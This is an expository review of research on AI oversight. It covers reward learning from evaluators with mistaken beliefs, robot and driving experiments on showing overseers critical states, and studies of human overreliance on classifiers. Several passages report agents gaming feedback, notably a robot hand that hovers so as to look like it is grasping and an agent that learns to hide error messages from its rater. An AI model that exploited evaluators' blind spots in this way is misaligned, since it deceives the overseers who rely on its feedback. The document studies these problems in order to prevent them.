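true return: G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩

feedback: G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

The same R appears in both, so the evaluator's values are sound even when her beliefs are false. The learning program is given λ and ε but not R. It computes values that explain her feedback, then applies them to what really happened. To keep the mathematics simple, Lang and Forré assume she gives each observation a number rather than comparing pairs.

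The robot hand example illustrates this with two features, "grasped" and "near the ball", and illustrative numbers. The evaluator cares only about grasping, so R = (1, 0). A real grasp has the features (1, 1) and a hover has (0, 1). When she watches through the front camera, she believes both have the features (1, 1), so she rates both at 1.

Values of (1, 0) fit these ratings, but so do values of (0, 1), which reward only being near the ball, and any other pair that adds up to 1. A clip of the hand far from the ball doesn't narrow the choice, because it has neither feature and every pair gives it 0. But the hover is worth nothing under (1, 0) and as much as a real grasp under (0, 1).

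Now a second camera films a hover from the side. The evaluator sees that the hand is near the ball but not holding it, so she believes (0, 1) and rates the clip at 0. Being near the ball must therefore be worth 0, which leaves 1 for grasping.

The table compares two programs that infer values from an evaluator's ratings. One takes the ratings at face value, which assumes that she believes what really happened. The other models her beliefs. Each entry gives the values of grasping and of being near that best fit the average ratings.

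| Clips filmed from the side | Ratings at face value | Beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | Any two values that add up to 1 |
| One hover in ten | (0.1, 0.9) | (1, 0) |
| All | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With only the front camera, the face-value program learns exactly the wrong values. Adding side views for a tenth of the hovers barely changes the result, because the program averages those ratings with nine times as many misleading ones. The program that models beliefs needs only one side view to learn the right values, because it treats the other ratings as describing a grasp that never happened.

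### Ambiguity and completeness

Lang and Forré define ambiguity as everything about the true returns that the feedback leaves open. Write E(v) for the ratings that values v would give to all observations, and Λ(v) for the true returns they would give to all trajectories. V is the set of values that the program considers possible. Then:

ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

The kernel, ker(E), contains every v for which E(v) = 0. Adding such a v to the evaluator's values would change none of her ratings. Applying Λ to v gives the change in the true returns. With only the front camera, v = (1, −1) is in the kernel, because a clip she believes to be (1, 1) gets 1 − 1 = 0. But adding this v changes the return of a hover by −1, so her ratings leave the true returns ambiguous.

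A belief model is complete if its ambiguity contains nothing but zero, in which case the feedback determines the true return of every trajectory. Lang and Forré prove that a model is complete if the features of every trajectory are a weighted sum of features that the evaluator believed she saw:

λ(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) × ε(o)

The true returns are then the same weighted sums of her ratings. If V places no limits on the values, this condition is also necessary.

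Completeness can hold even when the evaluator is wrong about some observations. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, she rates blocks of code by four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She misses a security flaw in one valid block. But if she never notices a security flaw in any block, her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes such flaws, and even a reward function that favours flaws is compatible with her ratings.

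Adding one block in which she notices a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the flaw in the other block. She believes the two blocks differ only in the flaw, so the difference between her ratings is the value she puts on it. But a program that assumed she had noticed both flaws would treat the blocks as having the same features but different ratings. It would average the ratings and put the penalty for a flaw at half its true size.

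Prior knowledge can replace some of the observations. The robot's designers could specify in advance that being near the ball has no value in itself. V would then contain only values of the form (a, 0), and the front-camera ratings would give a = 1. For more complex tasks, designers may not know which values to exclude.

### When the belief model is not exact

Nobody has a full list of the features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model can stand in for the true one. A model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the true one allows. Marking the substitute's parts with a hat, the condition is:

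for every v in V, some v̂ in V̂ gives Λ̂(v̂) = Λ(v) and Ê(v̂) = E(v)

If the substitute covers the true model and is complete, any values that explain the feedback under the substitute give the true returns. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true model, and may have more.

A substitute covers the true model if a single linear translation turns the substitute's features into the evaluator's, both for what happened and for what she believed. For the robot hand, a program could use "held" and "near but not held" instead of "grasped" and "near". "Grasped" is then the same as "held", and "near" is the sum of the program's two features. The translation leaves a real hover as (0, 1) and changes a hover that she mistook for a grasp from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

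A substitute can also make distinctions that the evaluator doesn't. Lang and Forré describe a hand that has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, with an evaluator who watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower. She doesn't care which way round the scene is, but the program treats mirror images as different situations. If it lets them have different values, a reward of 1 for pressing in one and −1 in the other cancels out in every rating, and ambiguity remains. Requiring mirror images to have the same value removes the ambiguity.

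Lang and colleagues had earlier tested belief modelling on four versions of the installation tasks, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they specified exactly. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three versions. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine which policy was best. In the version that failed, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. The ratings gave only an average value for the two cases, so the agent could still learn to hide errors.

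They also proved a limit on the damage from a slightly wrong belief model. If the ambiguity is zero and the assumed beliefs are off by at most a small amount ρ, then the inferred return G̃ satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

where Q depends on the true beliefs and on how rewards add up to returns. The limit can still be loose if Q is large. If there is ambiguity, even an exact belief model offers no such protection. Lang and colleagues give a case in which some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard training does.

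### Using a foundation model to represent beliefs

Writing out an evaluator's beliefs by hand would be impractical for most real tasks. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as the ones behind chatbots. These representations are the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes an input. The method has three steps:

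1. Give the model what the evaluator saw, adapt it to interpret this as she would, and record its internal numbers as ε̂(o).
2. Learn one weight for each number, so that the weighted sum predicts her rating.
3. Give the original model the full trajectory and apply the same weights to its internal numbers, λ̂(ξ), to estimate the true return.

In the simplest case, the evaluator has the skill to judge but lacks information. The model then needs no adaptation, because it too will lack whatever the camera or log does not record. This is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model is trained only on what the evaluator saw and is later applied to full trajectories.

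If the evaluator also lacks skill, the model has to reproduce her misunderstandings. Lang and Forré suggest telling it to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They support the idea with research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal numbers linearly into features that people can interpret.

The adaptation might change what the model writes without changing its internal representations. Lang and Forré cite studies in which researchers could sometimes read from these representations whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false. Suppose a model told to think like the evaluator describes the hover as a grasp but still represents it internally as a hover. Step 2 would then attach her high rating to hovering, the same mistake as in face-value training.

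Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and did not test it. They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) don't test the proposal either, but *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* addresses a related problem, in which a learning program must estimate what it can't observe. They prove limits on how much the program's estimation errors, rather than an evaluator's, distort the learned reward.

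### Correcting beliefs or modelling them

OpenAI addressed the robot hand problem by changing the interface, adding thick white lines to the picture to make it easier for evaluators to judge depth. This fix didn't require a theory of what evaluators believed, because the display itself showed the gap between the hand and the ball. It also helps a person supervising the robot in use, who can see that the hand is empty and stop it.

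But someone has to discover the false belief before anyone can design a display to correct it. The evaluator must also be able to use what she sees. In Lang and Forré's example of an attempted mathematical proof, she may see every line and still not know whether the proof is correct, so a better display won't help. More information also takes time to read, and if evaluators reward an agent for supplying it, the agent may learn to produce more than they need.

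Modelling evaluators' beliefs can work without a better display, and it can use ratings that people gave under a misleading one. But it requires an accurate account of what each evaluator believed, and people may interpret the same clip differently. It also fails for any kind of fault that an evaluator never notices, unless prior knowledge supplies the missing information. And it doesn't improve the evaluator's own understanding, so a supervisor who wrongly thinks the hand is holding the ball will still let the robot continue, however well the training program accounts for her mistake.

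The two remedies can also interfere with each other. Suppose the white lines let the evaluator recognise every hover, so she now rates hovers at 0 and grasps at 1. If the program still assumes that she mistakes hovers for grasps, it will have two different ratings for the same believed features. With equal numbers of each, the best fit is any pair of values that add up to 0.5, including (0, 0.5), which rewards only being near. A program that takes her ratings at face value would now infer the correct values. The belief model therefore needs to be updated when the display changes.

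Used together, they could reduce the resources needed to collect good feedback. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few complete views, which take more resources to provide, with many partial ones. A belief model would let the complete views correct the interpretation of the partial ones, as the single side view did for the hand. The complete views would then be most useful for faults that evaluators never notice in the partial ones.

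## Experiments with robots and simulated agents: watching selected behaviour

The teaching methods described earlier choose demonstrations for an assumed observer, but a real person may learn differently. Another approach ranks situations by how much the choice of action matters and shows people the highest-ranked ones, without assuming how people learn. *I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car that reaches the motorway exit it needs. Driving on would mean a long detour, so this moment is worth showing, unlike the miles of lane-keeping before it.

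### Ranking situations by importance

In 2018, Huang and colleagues proposed two tests for whether a state is critical. The first uses entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions:

s is critical if H(s) < t, where H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) × log π(a | s)

Entropy is low when the policy nearly always picks one of a few actions. The second test uses Q(s, a), the total reward that follows from an action:

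s is critical if max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The left side is the reward the system would lose, on average, by acting at random at that moment. In both tests, the threshold t sets how many states qualify.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the best action with the worst one instead:

importance of s = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

These measures can rank the same situations differently. Suppose a car has ten steering options, and each safe option is worth 10 while each one that causes a crash is worth −90. The table assumes that the policy chooses evenly among the safe options.

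| Situation | Entropy (bits) | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten options are safe | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine are safe, one causes a crash | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| One is safe, nine cause a crash | 0 | 90 | 100 |

The HIGHLIGHTS formula gives the last two situations equal importance, because a crash is possible in both. The other two measures give the second situation a score close to that of an empty road, because almost any choice would do. An overseer who wants to know whether the car can handle difficult moments should see the third situation. But if she suspects a rare fault that makes the car swerve into barriers, she also needs to see the second.

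The entropy test works only for policies trained in a particular way. Ordinary training can produce a policy that picks a single action in every state, so the test marks every state as critical. Huang and colleagues used a method that also rewards the policy for acting randomly, so it learns to be selective only where the choice affects its reward. They still found action values more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy without varying its behaviour, for instance by choosing among steering commands that the simulator caps at the same limit.

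A list of the highest-ranked states would contain many near-duplicates, since a car behind a braking lorry stays in a critical state for many time steps. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues ran each driving policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the most critical tenth. They sorted these 1,000 states into ten clusters, judging similarity by the values in the last hidden layer of the policy's neural network, and showed people the most critical state from each cluster. Amir and Amir also tried a version of HIGHLIGHTS that favours variety. People judged agents' capabilities better with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with baseline summaries, and better still with the more varied ones.

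All of these rankings depend on what the system has learned. If a car has not learned that red lights matter, it will assign similar values to stopping and driving on, and red lights will not appear among its critical states. The overseer therefore has to compare the list with her own idea of what is critical. Huang and colleagues describe a car whose critical states are red lights, pedestrians on crosswalks and empty crosswalks. One passenger might refuse to ride in it because stopping at an empty crosswalk makes no sense. Another might accept the ride but prepare to take over when someone crosses the road away from a crosswalk, since the list included no such scene.

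### Taking over after seeing critical states

Huang and colleagues first tested whether people notice such problems, using Pong, a simple video game in which a player returns a ball with a paddle. They divided 72 people into six groups. One group learned only that the policy won 95 per cent of its games. Each of the others saw a small, hand-made set of critical states. One set was sound, and the other four each had a single flaw: a missing critical state, a state that was not really critical (in a mild and a stronger version), or a critical state with the wrong action. Participants then said whether they would take control in each of six situations, two of which were critical.

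People who saw the wrong action reacted most strongly. Compared with the group that saw the sound set, they trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help. They also took over more often, even in a situation where the paddle still had plenty of time to reach the ball. So seeing one mistake lowered their confidence in the policy even in situations unlike the one where it occurred.

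The missing state had much less effect. People should have inferred from it that the policy would fail when the paddle had to move up at once, but their trust did not fall. The groups that saw a missing or unnecessary critical state took over slightly more often in the two critical situations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05). With about 12 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects. Noticing an absence is also harder than noticing a mistake, because the overseer has to remember what ought to be there.

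Almost half of the participants who saw the sound set still took over in critical situations, although they had watched the policy act correctly in similar ones. Participants who saw this set tended to take over less often than those who knew only the win rate. Many participants apparently took over because a situation was dangerous, whether or not the policy could handle it.

The second experiment used the two highway driving programs described earlier. They crashed at similar rates, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people each learned about both programs. One group saw ten critical states per program, another watched each program drive for a minute, and a third saw each program act in randomly chosen states. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

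People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse program than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no such difference. A minute of ordinary driving, roughly what a passenger gets from a test ride, was not enough to reveal which program was worse.

Seeing the critical states also made people less inclined to take over from either program. Taking over is a hit if the program would have failed and a false alarm if it would have coped. Fewer takeovers could mean fewer false alarms, fewer hits or both, and Huang and colleagues did not separate these. Their main comparison averaged the answers over all seven critical situations, although the worse program was known to fail in two of them where the better one succeeded. The result therefore shows that people could tell which program deserved less trust, but not that they knew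 when to intervene.

Intervening would not always have helped, either. The programs could steer but not brake or accelerate, and the surrounding cars were all slower, so many of the crashes were unavoidable.

Ratings of trust showed little benefit and were less informative than the questions about taking over. People who had seen the critical states tended to rate the better program higher, but the only significant difference was in how much they agreed with each program's choice of critical states.

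### Learning what a car values

In their 2017 experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether people can learn a car's reward function from demonstrations chosen for an assumed observer. They could not ask participants to write down reward weights, so they asked them to recognise the car's driving. Each participant saw six new traffic situations with four possible paths in each, and picked the path that best matched the car's style. The correct answers covered six manoeuvres:

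- merging ahead of another car or behind it
- following a slower car or passing it
- speeding up in front of a tailgater or changing lanes

Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer scored the confidence rating and a wrong answer scored its negative, so an answer given with a confidence of 6 scored 6 if right and −6 if wrong. This measure penalises an interface that makes people more certain without making them more accurate.

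Huang and colleagues had 161 participants after excluding people who failed an attention check. People learned little better from most sequences built for approximate observers than from the single demonstration chosen for an exact observer. The best sequence, built for observers who can't tell similar-looking paths apart, did significantly better (p = 0.025). But the researchers picked it because it scored highest of the five they tried, so its measured advantage is probably larger than its real one.

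Showing people more demonstrations did not in itself help, as the number in a sequence had almost no correlation with how well people did (r = 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

A harder baseline was a car that drives without teaching. For this comparison, a further 28 valid participants saw eight randomly chosen situations. The best teaching sequence did not significantly outperform the random situations (p = 0.23), and the demonstration chosen for the exact observer seemed to do worse than they did.

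This is probably because, as described earlier, people who have seen a car only merge in front tend to expect that it always will. Participants who had seen only one of two opposite manoeuvres did worse on the other than participants who had seen neither. The researchers counted each example of the tested kind as helpful and, if there were none, each example of its opposite as harmful. The resulting number correlated strongly with participants' scores (r = 0.83).

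The researchers then changed the sequences to cover every manoeuvre and tested them on 53 more people. Sequences that covered every manoeuvre with otherwise random examples did not significantly beat the original random sequence (p = 0.159). Those with examples chosen for the best approximate observer narrowly did (p = 0.049). However, the researchers did not correct for making several such comparisons, and 0.049 would not be significant after a standard correction for even two.

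The evidence that examples chosen with an observer model work better than ordinary ones is therefore weak. The effect of one-sided examples, however, suggests a practical risk. A manufacturer that shows customers only clips of a car giving way could leave them worse at predicting when it will cut in than if they had seen no clips.

### Copying examples or inferring goals

Lage and colleagues tested in 2019 whether people predict an agent's actions by inferring its goals or by copying what it did in the most similar example. They gave each of 147 people one of two tasks. In one, an agent moved across a grid of coloured tiles. In the other, it chose which of two drugs to give a simulated HIV patient, based on six blood measurements that participants saw as bar charts. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and the drugs. Half the participants in each task saw a summary of the agent's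 behaviour designed for someone who infers rewards, and the rest saw one designed for someone who imitates. Everyone then predicted nine further actions and described how they had decided.

In the medical task, 78 per cent described some form of imitation, such as looking for a chart with similar bars. Only one person described working out what a treatment was for. People given the summary designed for imitators predicted correctly 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the other summary and 25 per cent for guessing.

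In the grid task, 27 per cent of participants described inferring the agent's goal, 15 per cent described imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. Participants scored about the same with either summary (38 and 37 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing). Those who described inferring a goal were right 66 per cent of the time, and those who described imitation 27 per cent. But even the goal-inferring group did no better with the summary designed for them than with the other one.

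A correct guess about how people reason improved the summary in one task and made no difference in the other. The benefits were much larger in the computer simulations, where a program that reasoned as its summary assumed got 67 to 78 per cent of the medical questions right and 78 to 100 per cent of the grid questions. People did far worse, partly because they looked at features that neither model included, such as the overall shape of a bar chart.

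In a later experiment, reasoning about rewards was far more common than imitation. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked 25 people to explain their predictions about robots in two grid tasks. Fifteen mostly wrote about costs and rewards, for instance that fetching an object would add too many steps to be worthwhile. Only two mostly referred back to earlier examples. The people who reasoned about rewards also tended to predict better. But people who are good at the task may find it easier to explain their predictions in these terms, so the result doesn't prove that teaching others to reason this way would help.

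### Correcting people as they learn

In 2022, Lee and colleagues tested demonstrations chosen to contradict what the observer probably expected. Their 212 participants learned about agents in three grid tasks, then predicted each agent's path in new grids. Overall, these demonstrations did not improve predictions. Accuracy was 44 per cent on hard questions and 83 per cent on easy ones, compared with 37 and 90 per cent for people who saw demonstrations chosen by the older method. People also found the surprising demonstrations more tiring, replayed them more often and took longer over the test questions.

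The researchers suspected that the first few demonstrations were too surprising to follow. A teacher watching a student's face would notice this and slow down, but a fixed sequence of demonstrations can't adjust.

In 2024, Lee and colleagues tested whether checking people's understanding along the way would help. They divided 204 people into three equal groups. The first saw only demonstrations. The second also took short tests and saw the correct path after a wrong answer. The third received the full programme described earlier, which adds further demonstrations and tests after a mistake. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups.

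Afterwards, everyone predicted the robot's path in six new grids per task. The researchers scored these predictions by regret, which is how much less reward the predicted path earns than the robot's best path:

regret = reward of the best path − reward of the predicted path

Suppose the delivery robot meets a patch of mud with a penalty of 3 for crossing it, and going around adds four steps with a penalty of 1 each. The robot will go through the mud, so a person who predicts the detour has a regret of 4 − 3 = 1. If the detour added eight steps, the same mistake would have a regret of 5. Counting right and wrong answers would give both mistakes the same weight, although the second shows a much worse misunderstanding of how the robot weighs mud against distance.

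Average regret was 0.42 for people who saw only demonstrations and 0.24 for those who received the full programme of tests and corrections, a reduction of 43 per cent (p = 0.027). Most of the reduction came from the harder of two tasks, in which a robot could fetch a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each later step. To predict its path, people had to weigh the detour to the skateboard against the distance left to the goal. Average regret there fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The overall averages imply a much smaller fall in the other task, which involved a delivery, from about 0.22 to 0.15.

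The prediction errors in the delivery task were small to begin with. If Lee and colleagues scored the test with their reward weights scaled to length 1, each wasted step lowered the reward by about 0.21, so the average prediction was off by about one step or less.

The improvement could come from practice at predicting or from demonstrations tailored to each person's mistakes. The group with tests and simple feedback had an average regret of 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the practice, which the first group never got during the lessons. This matters to a company that trains overseers because a fixed quiz is far easier to build than a program that tracks what each person believes.

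All three groups rated their understanding of the robot similarly, so people who had learned more did not notice it. In the skateboard task, the group with tests and simple feedback found the lessons less usable than the group that only watched did, and several people in the tested group asked for more demonstrations. Tests can make people more aware of what they don't know, so a developer who chose between these interfaces by user satisfaction might well reject one that improves predictions.

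Narayan tried to extend this approach with a method from mathematics teaching, in which students find and correct the mistake in a worked example. She took the most common wrong answers from Lee and colleagues' earlier participants and showed each as a path the robot might take. Twelve people had to explain what was wrong with these paths and correct them. Another 13 predicted the robot's paths and explained their reasoning, and 14 only made predictions. All took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 of the 39 returned for a second test one to one and a half days later.

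The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The three groups did not differ significantly on either test or in how much their results changed between the two. Average performance rose slightly in the two groups that wrote explanations and fell in the group that didn't, which Narayan presents as a sign of better retention. But a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret), and only 8 of the 13 people who had explained their own predictions came back. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and possibly 40.

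Oversight also depends on whether people remember what they have learned. A passenger may watch demonstrations when she buys a car and not need to take over until months later. The other experiments here tested people soon after the lesson, so they can't show how quickly the benefit fades.

### Summaries of robot teams and answers to questions

Someone overseeing several robots must also predict how they will work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies teams in which each robot has its own policy and sees only what is nearby. No robot records everything the team does, so a program has to combine their separate records.

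Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire and then helps to lift an injured person, while robot 2 clears some rubble and then helps with the same lift. These two records show that putting out the fire and clearing the rubble both come before the lift, but not which of the two comes first. The program draws this as a Hasse diagram, a chart with arrows only between tasks whose order is known. If two robots carry out a task together, the chart shows it once, with both their names.

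Boggess and colleagues turned these charts into a combined summary, with a table of which robot does what, a list of ordering rules, and the three most common plans from 100 simulated runs. Twenty people used both this summary and separate flow charts for each robot, answering six questions with each format, such as whether one task must always come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the combined summary and 3.1 with the separate charts, and took about the same time with both. Although they knew their scores when they rated the two formats, they rated the combined summary significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

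These questions mostly tested whether people could find information that the combined summary stated directly and the separate charts did not. Finding such information is useful to someone coordinating a rescue, but it is easier than predicting behaviour in a situation the summary doesn't cover.

In a second experiment, 21 people received written answers to three types of question: when robots do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. The new answers separated what must happen from what may happen. For example, two robots must wait for task A before they start task C, and may also have to wait for task B. The older method, designed for single robots, listed only definite conditions. For all three types of question, people predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with the new answers than with the older ones. They also rated the new answers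 higher on all seven qualities.

People saw small examples, with four robots and four tasks for the questions about when something happens. The method's results on larger examples suggest that it would be less helpful there. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to one such question listed 153 conditions that might apply and none that definitely did. In a rescue simulation with nine robots and seven tasks, each of the 100 runs produced a different chart, so there was no most common plan to show. The program can still describe each run accurately, but these descriptions give an overseer little help in predicting the next run.

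The participants in these experiments did not choose their own questions. Lee and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Qian and Unhelkar that let people request particular demonstrations from an agent. People learned best, and were most satisfied, when they chose some of the demonstrations and the program chose the others. This is probably because people know what confuses them but can't ask about situations they haven't thought of.

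Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sukkerd and colleagues, which suggests that demonstrations help people understand a robot's policy even when they already know the exact numerical rewards. Someone who knows that the penalty is 3 for mud and 1 for each step still has to work out the best route, and this gets harder as the number of features grows.

### What small simulated worlds can show

Researchers can measure people's beliefs precisely in simulated worlds, because they know what the agent will do in every test situation and can calculate how serious each wrong prediction is. They can also control what participants know beforehand. Lee and colleagues replaced mud and charging stations with coloured shapes, so that people had to learn the penalties from the robot's behaviour rather than from their own ideas about mud. When one group predicts better than another in such a test, the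 demonstrations or the practice must have taught the better group something about the agent.

But disguising the task removes knowledge that a real overseer would rely on. The passenger in a self-driving car can spot a missing red light only because she knows that red lights matter. Huang and colleagues accept that their method demands considerable mental effort from the overseer and assumes this kind of expertise, which she may lack in more complex tasks. Participants in the grid experiments didn't need it, because the researchers told them in advance which features affected the reward.

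Most of these experiments also left out the faults that an overseer is meant to catch. In the studies of reward learning by Huang and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, the agent always took the best path for its reward function. A participant who knew the rewards and planned well could therefore predict everything it did. A real delivery robot may have a faulty camera or meet an obstacle its designers never considered, and good predictions of its ideal behaviour would not reveal either problem.

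The highway experiment included a program with known weaknesses, but participants only said whether they would take control. They did not have to stay alert through an hour of uneventful driving, or decide within a second and then steer safely.

Suppose a car drives very well in every test, but some of its critical states make no sense, such as the empty crosswalks. The highway simulator could not show whether an overseer should trust the driving record or treat the odd states as a warning. Huang and colleagues suspect that such a car has misunderstood something about driving and will fail in situations unlike those it trained on, but they did not test this. An experiment would need to put the car into such situations and see whether the people who had noticed the odd states were also the ones who took over in time.

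## Experiments with classifiers and decision aids: explanations, error descriptions and training

Most of the robot experiments tested how well people predict a system that makes no mistakes. Mistakes are easier to study with decision aids, which recommend an answer and leave the decision to a person. For example, a doctor might see a prediction that a patient will soon be readmitted to hospital, and either accept or overrule it. Researchers can include wrong recommendations and measure how often people accept them. The main experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2023 and mostly used classifiers, which sort cases into categories, such as fake or genuine reviews.

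### A formula that people can read

Many developers assume that people who can see how a model works will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. Some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, in nearly every case, the same predicted prices.

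In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. For each of the twelve, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately (p < 0.001). But on ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula (p = 0.5). The model was more accurate than either group, so both would have done better by following it more closely.

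The last two apartments had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model added the full $350,000 for each bathroom despite this unusual ratio, so its predictions were far too high. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula corrected the model less than people who saw only its prediction (p = 0.003). This result held when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels. Seeing the two-feature formula gave people more accurate beliefs about the model but made them worse at correcting its largest mistake.

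This disadvantage did not appear in an experiment in which 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned there was a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who saw a formula had so many numbers in front of them that they overlooked the odd mix of rooms. They tested this on another 800 people by showing half of them a warning, in red, that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than people who saw only the predictions (p < 0.001). With the warning, both groups corrected the model more, and those who saw the formula did about as well as those who didn't.

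The effect of the warning doesn't quite prove that too much information was the cause, because the warning also included a request to take the unusual layout into account, a strong hint to adjust the model's predicted price. The researchers also knew which apartments needed a warning, whereas a developer would need another program to detect unusual cases.

Transparency did help the researchers themselves. They saw from the formula how much weight the model put on bathrooms, and designed the unusual apartments to exploit it. They had time to look for faults in advance, while the participants had to judge one apartment after another.

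### Which explanations help people predict a model

A simple formula can't describe most modern classifiers, so developers use other kinds of explanation. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five kinds on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The classifiers predicted either whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

- LIME lists the features that pushed the prediction up or down, with a weight for each.
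- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction will very probably stay the same.
- Prototype shows the most similar known case and the features that matter most for the match.
- Decision boundary shows a series of small changes that would flip the prediction.
- Composite combines the other four.

The table gives the change, in percentage points, in students' accuracy at predicting the classifier's output once they had the explanations. The left two columns group the answers by subject, and the right two group the same answers by type of test.

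| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only those for LIME on incomes (p = 0.014) and Prototype in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032) were statistically significant. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons. But the margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could also have missed useful effects. Students gave Composite some of the highest ratings, although it had no clear benefit.

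Individual answers suggest why some explanations help. One review said that a film "pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the classifier rated it positive. The students then predicted the classifier's rating of an edited version, in which a program had replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made a few other changes. LIME had shown that the original rating depended mainly on "funny" and "moment", which were still in the edited version. With LIME or Prototype, five of six answers were correct, up from three of six.

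In another case, Anchor's rule was that a review containing "bittersweet" would be rated positive. The altered review no longer contained the word, so the rule did not apply, and the students could not tell from the rule that the rating would change to negative. To predict when a model's prediction will change, people need to know what it depends on, and a rule for when it stays the same may not tell them that.

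### The effort of checking

Predicting a classifier's output is different from catching its mistakes. Many early experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that whether explanations help depends on how people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

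Suppose one in five recommendations is wrong, and an overseer earns 50 cents for each mistake she catches. Checking then earns her an average of 10 cents per recommendation. If checking feels like 15 cents' worth of effort, she will accept recommendations unchecked. An explanation that reduces the effort to 5 cents' worth makes checking worthwhile. But if the task is so easy that checking takes only 5 cents' worth of effort without an explanation, adding one makes little difference.

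Their experiments fit this account. On harder tasks, explanations reduced overreliance compared with predictions alone. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when the researchers offered a bonus for good work. Participants also gave up some pay to work with an AI whose explanations were clearer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. If so, paying overseers by the number of cases they process gives them a reason not to check the AI's output.

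However, an explanation can be easy to follow and still not help anyone check the answer. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists this as a separate reason why explanations fail. For example, anyone can use the apartment formula to confirm how the model arrived at a price, but the formula doesn't show whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom apartment.

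The overseer's decision to check also depends on how often she thinks the system is wrong. If she believes it makes a mistake one time in fifty rather than one in five, she expects to earn only 1 cent from each check and may not bother even when checking is easy.

### Errors that people can learn

An overseer who learns which kinds of case a system tends to get wrong can save effort by checking only those. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019), Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied how people learn a system's error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong.

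In one game, an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button that always gave the correct answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. The defects were random, so players could not learn to spot them and could only earn money by learning which visible features, such as shape, colour and size, predicted Marvin's mistakes.

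One player's record shows how slow this can be. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player first learned to distrust small red circles, but kept losing money on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds, she had worked out that the colour didn't matter.

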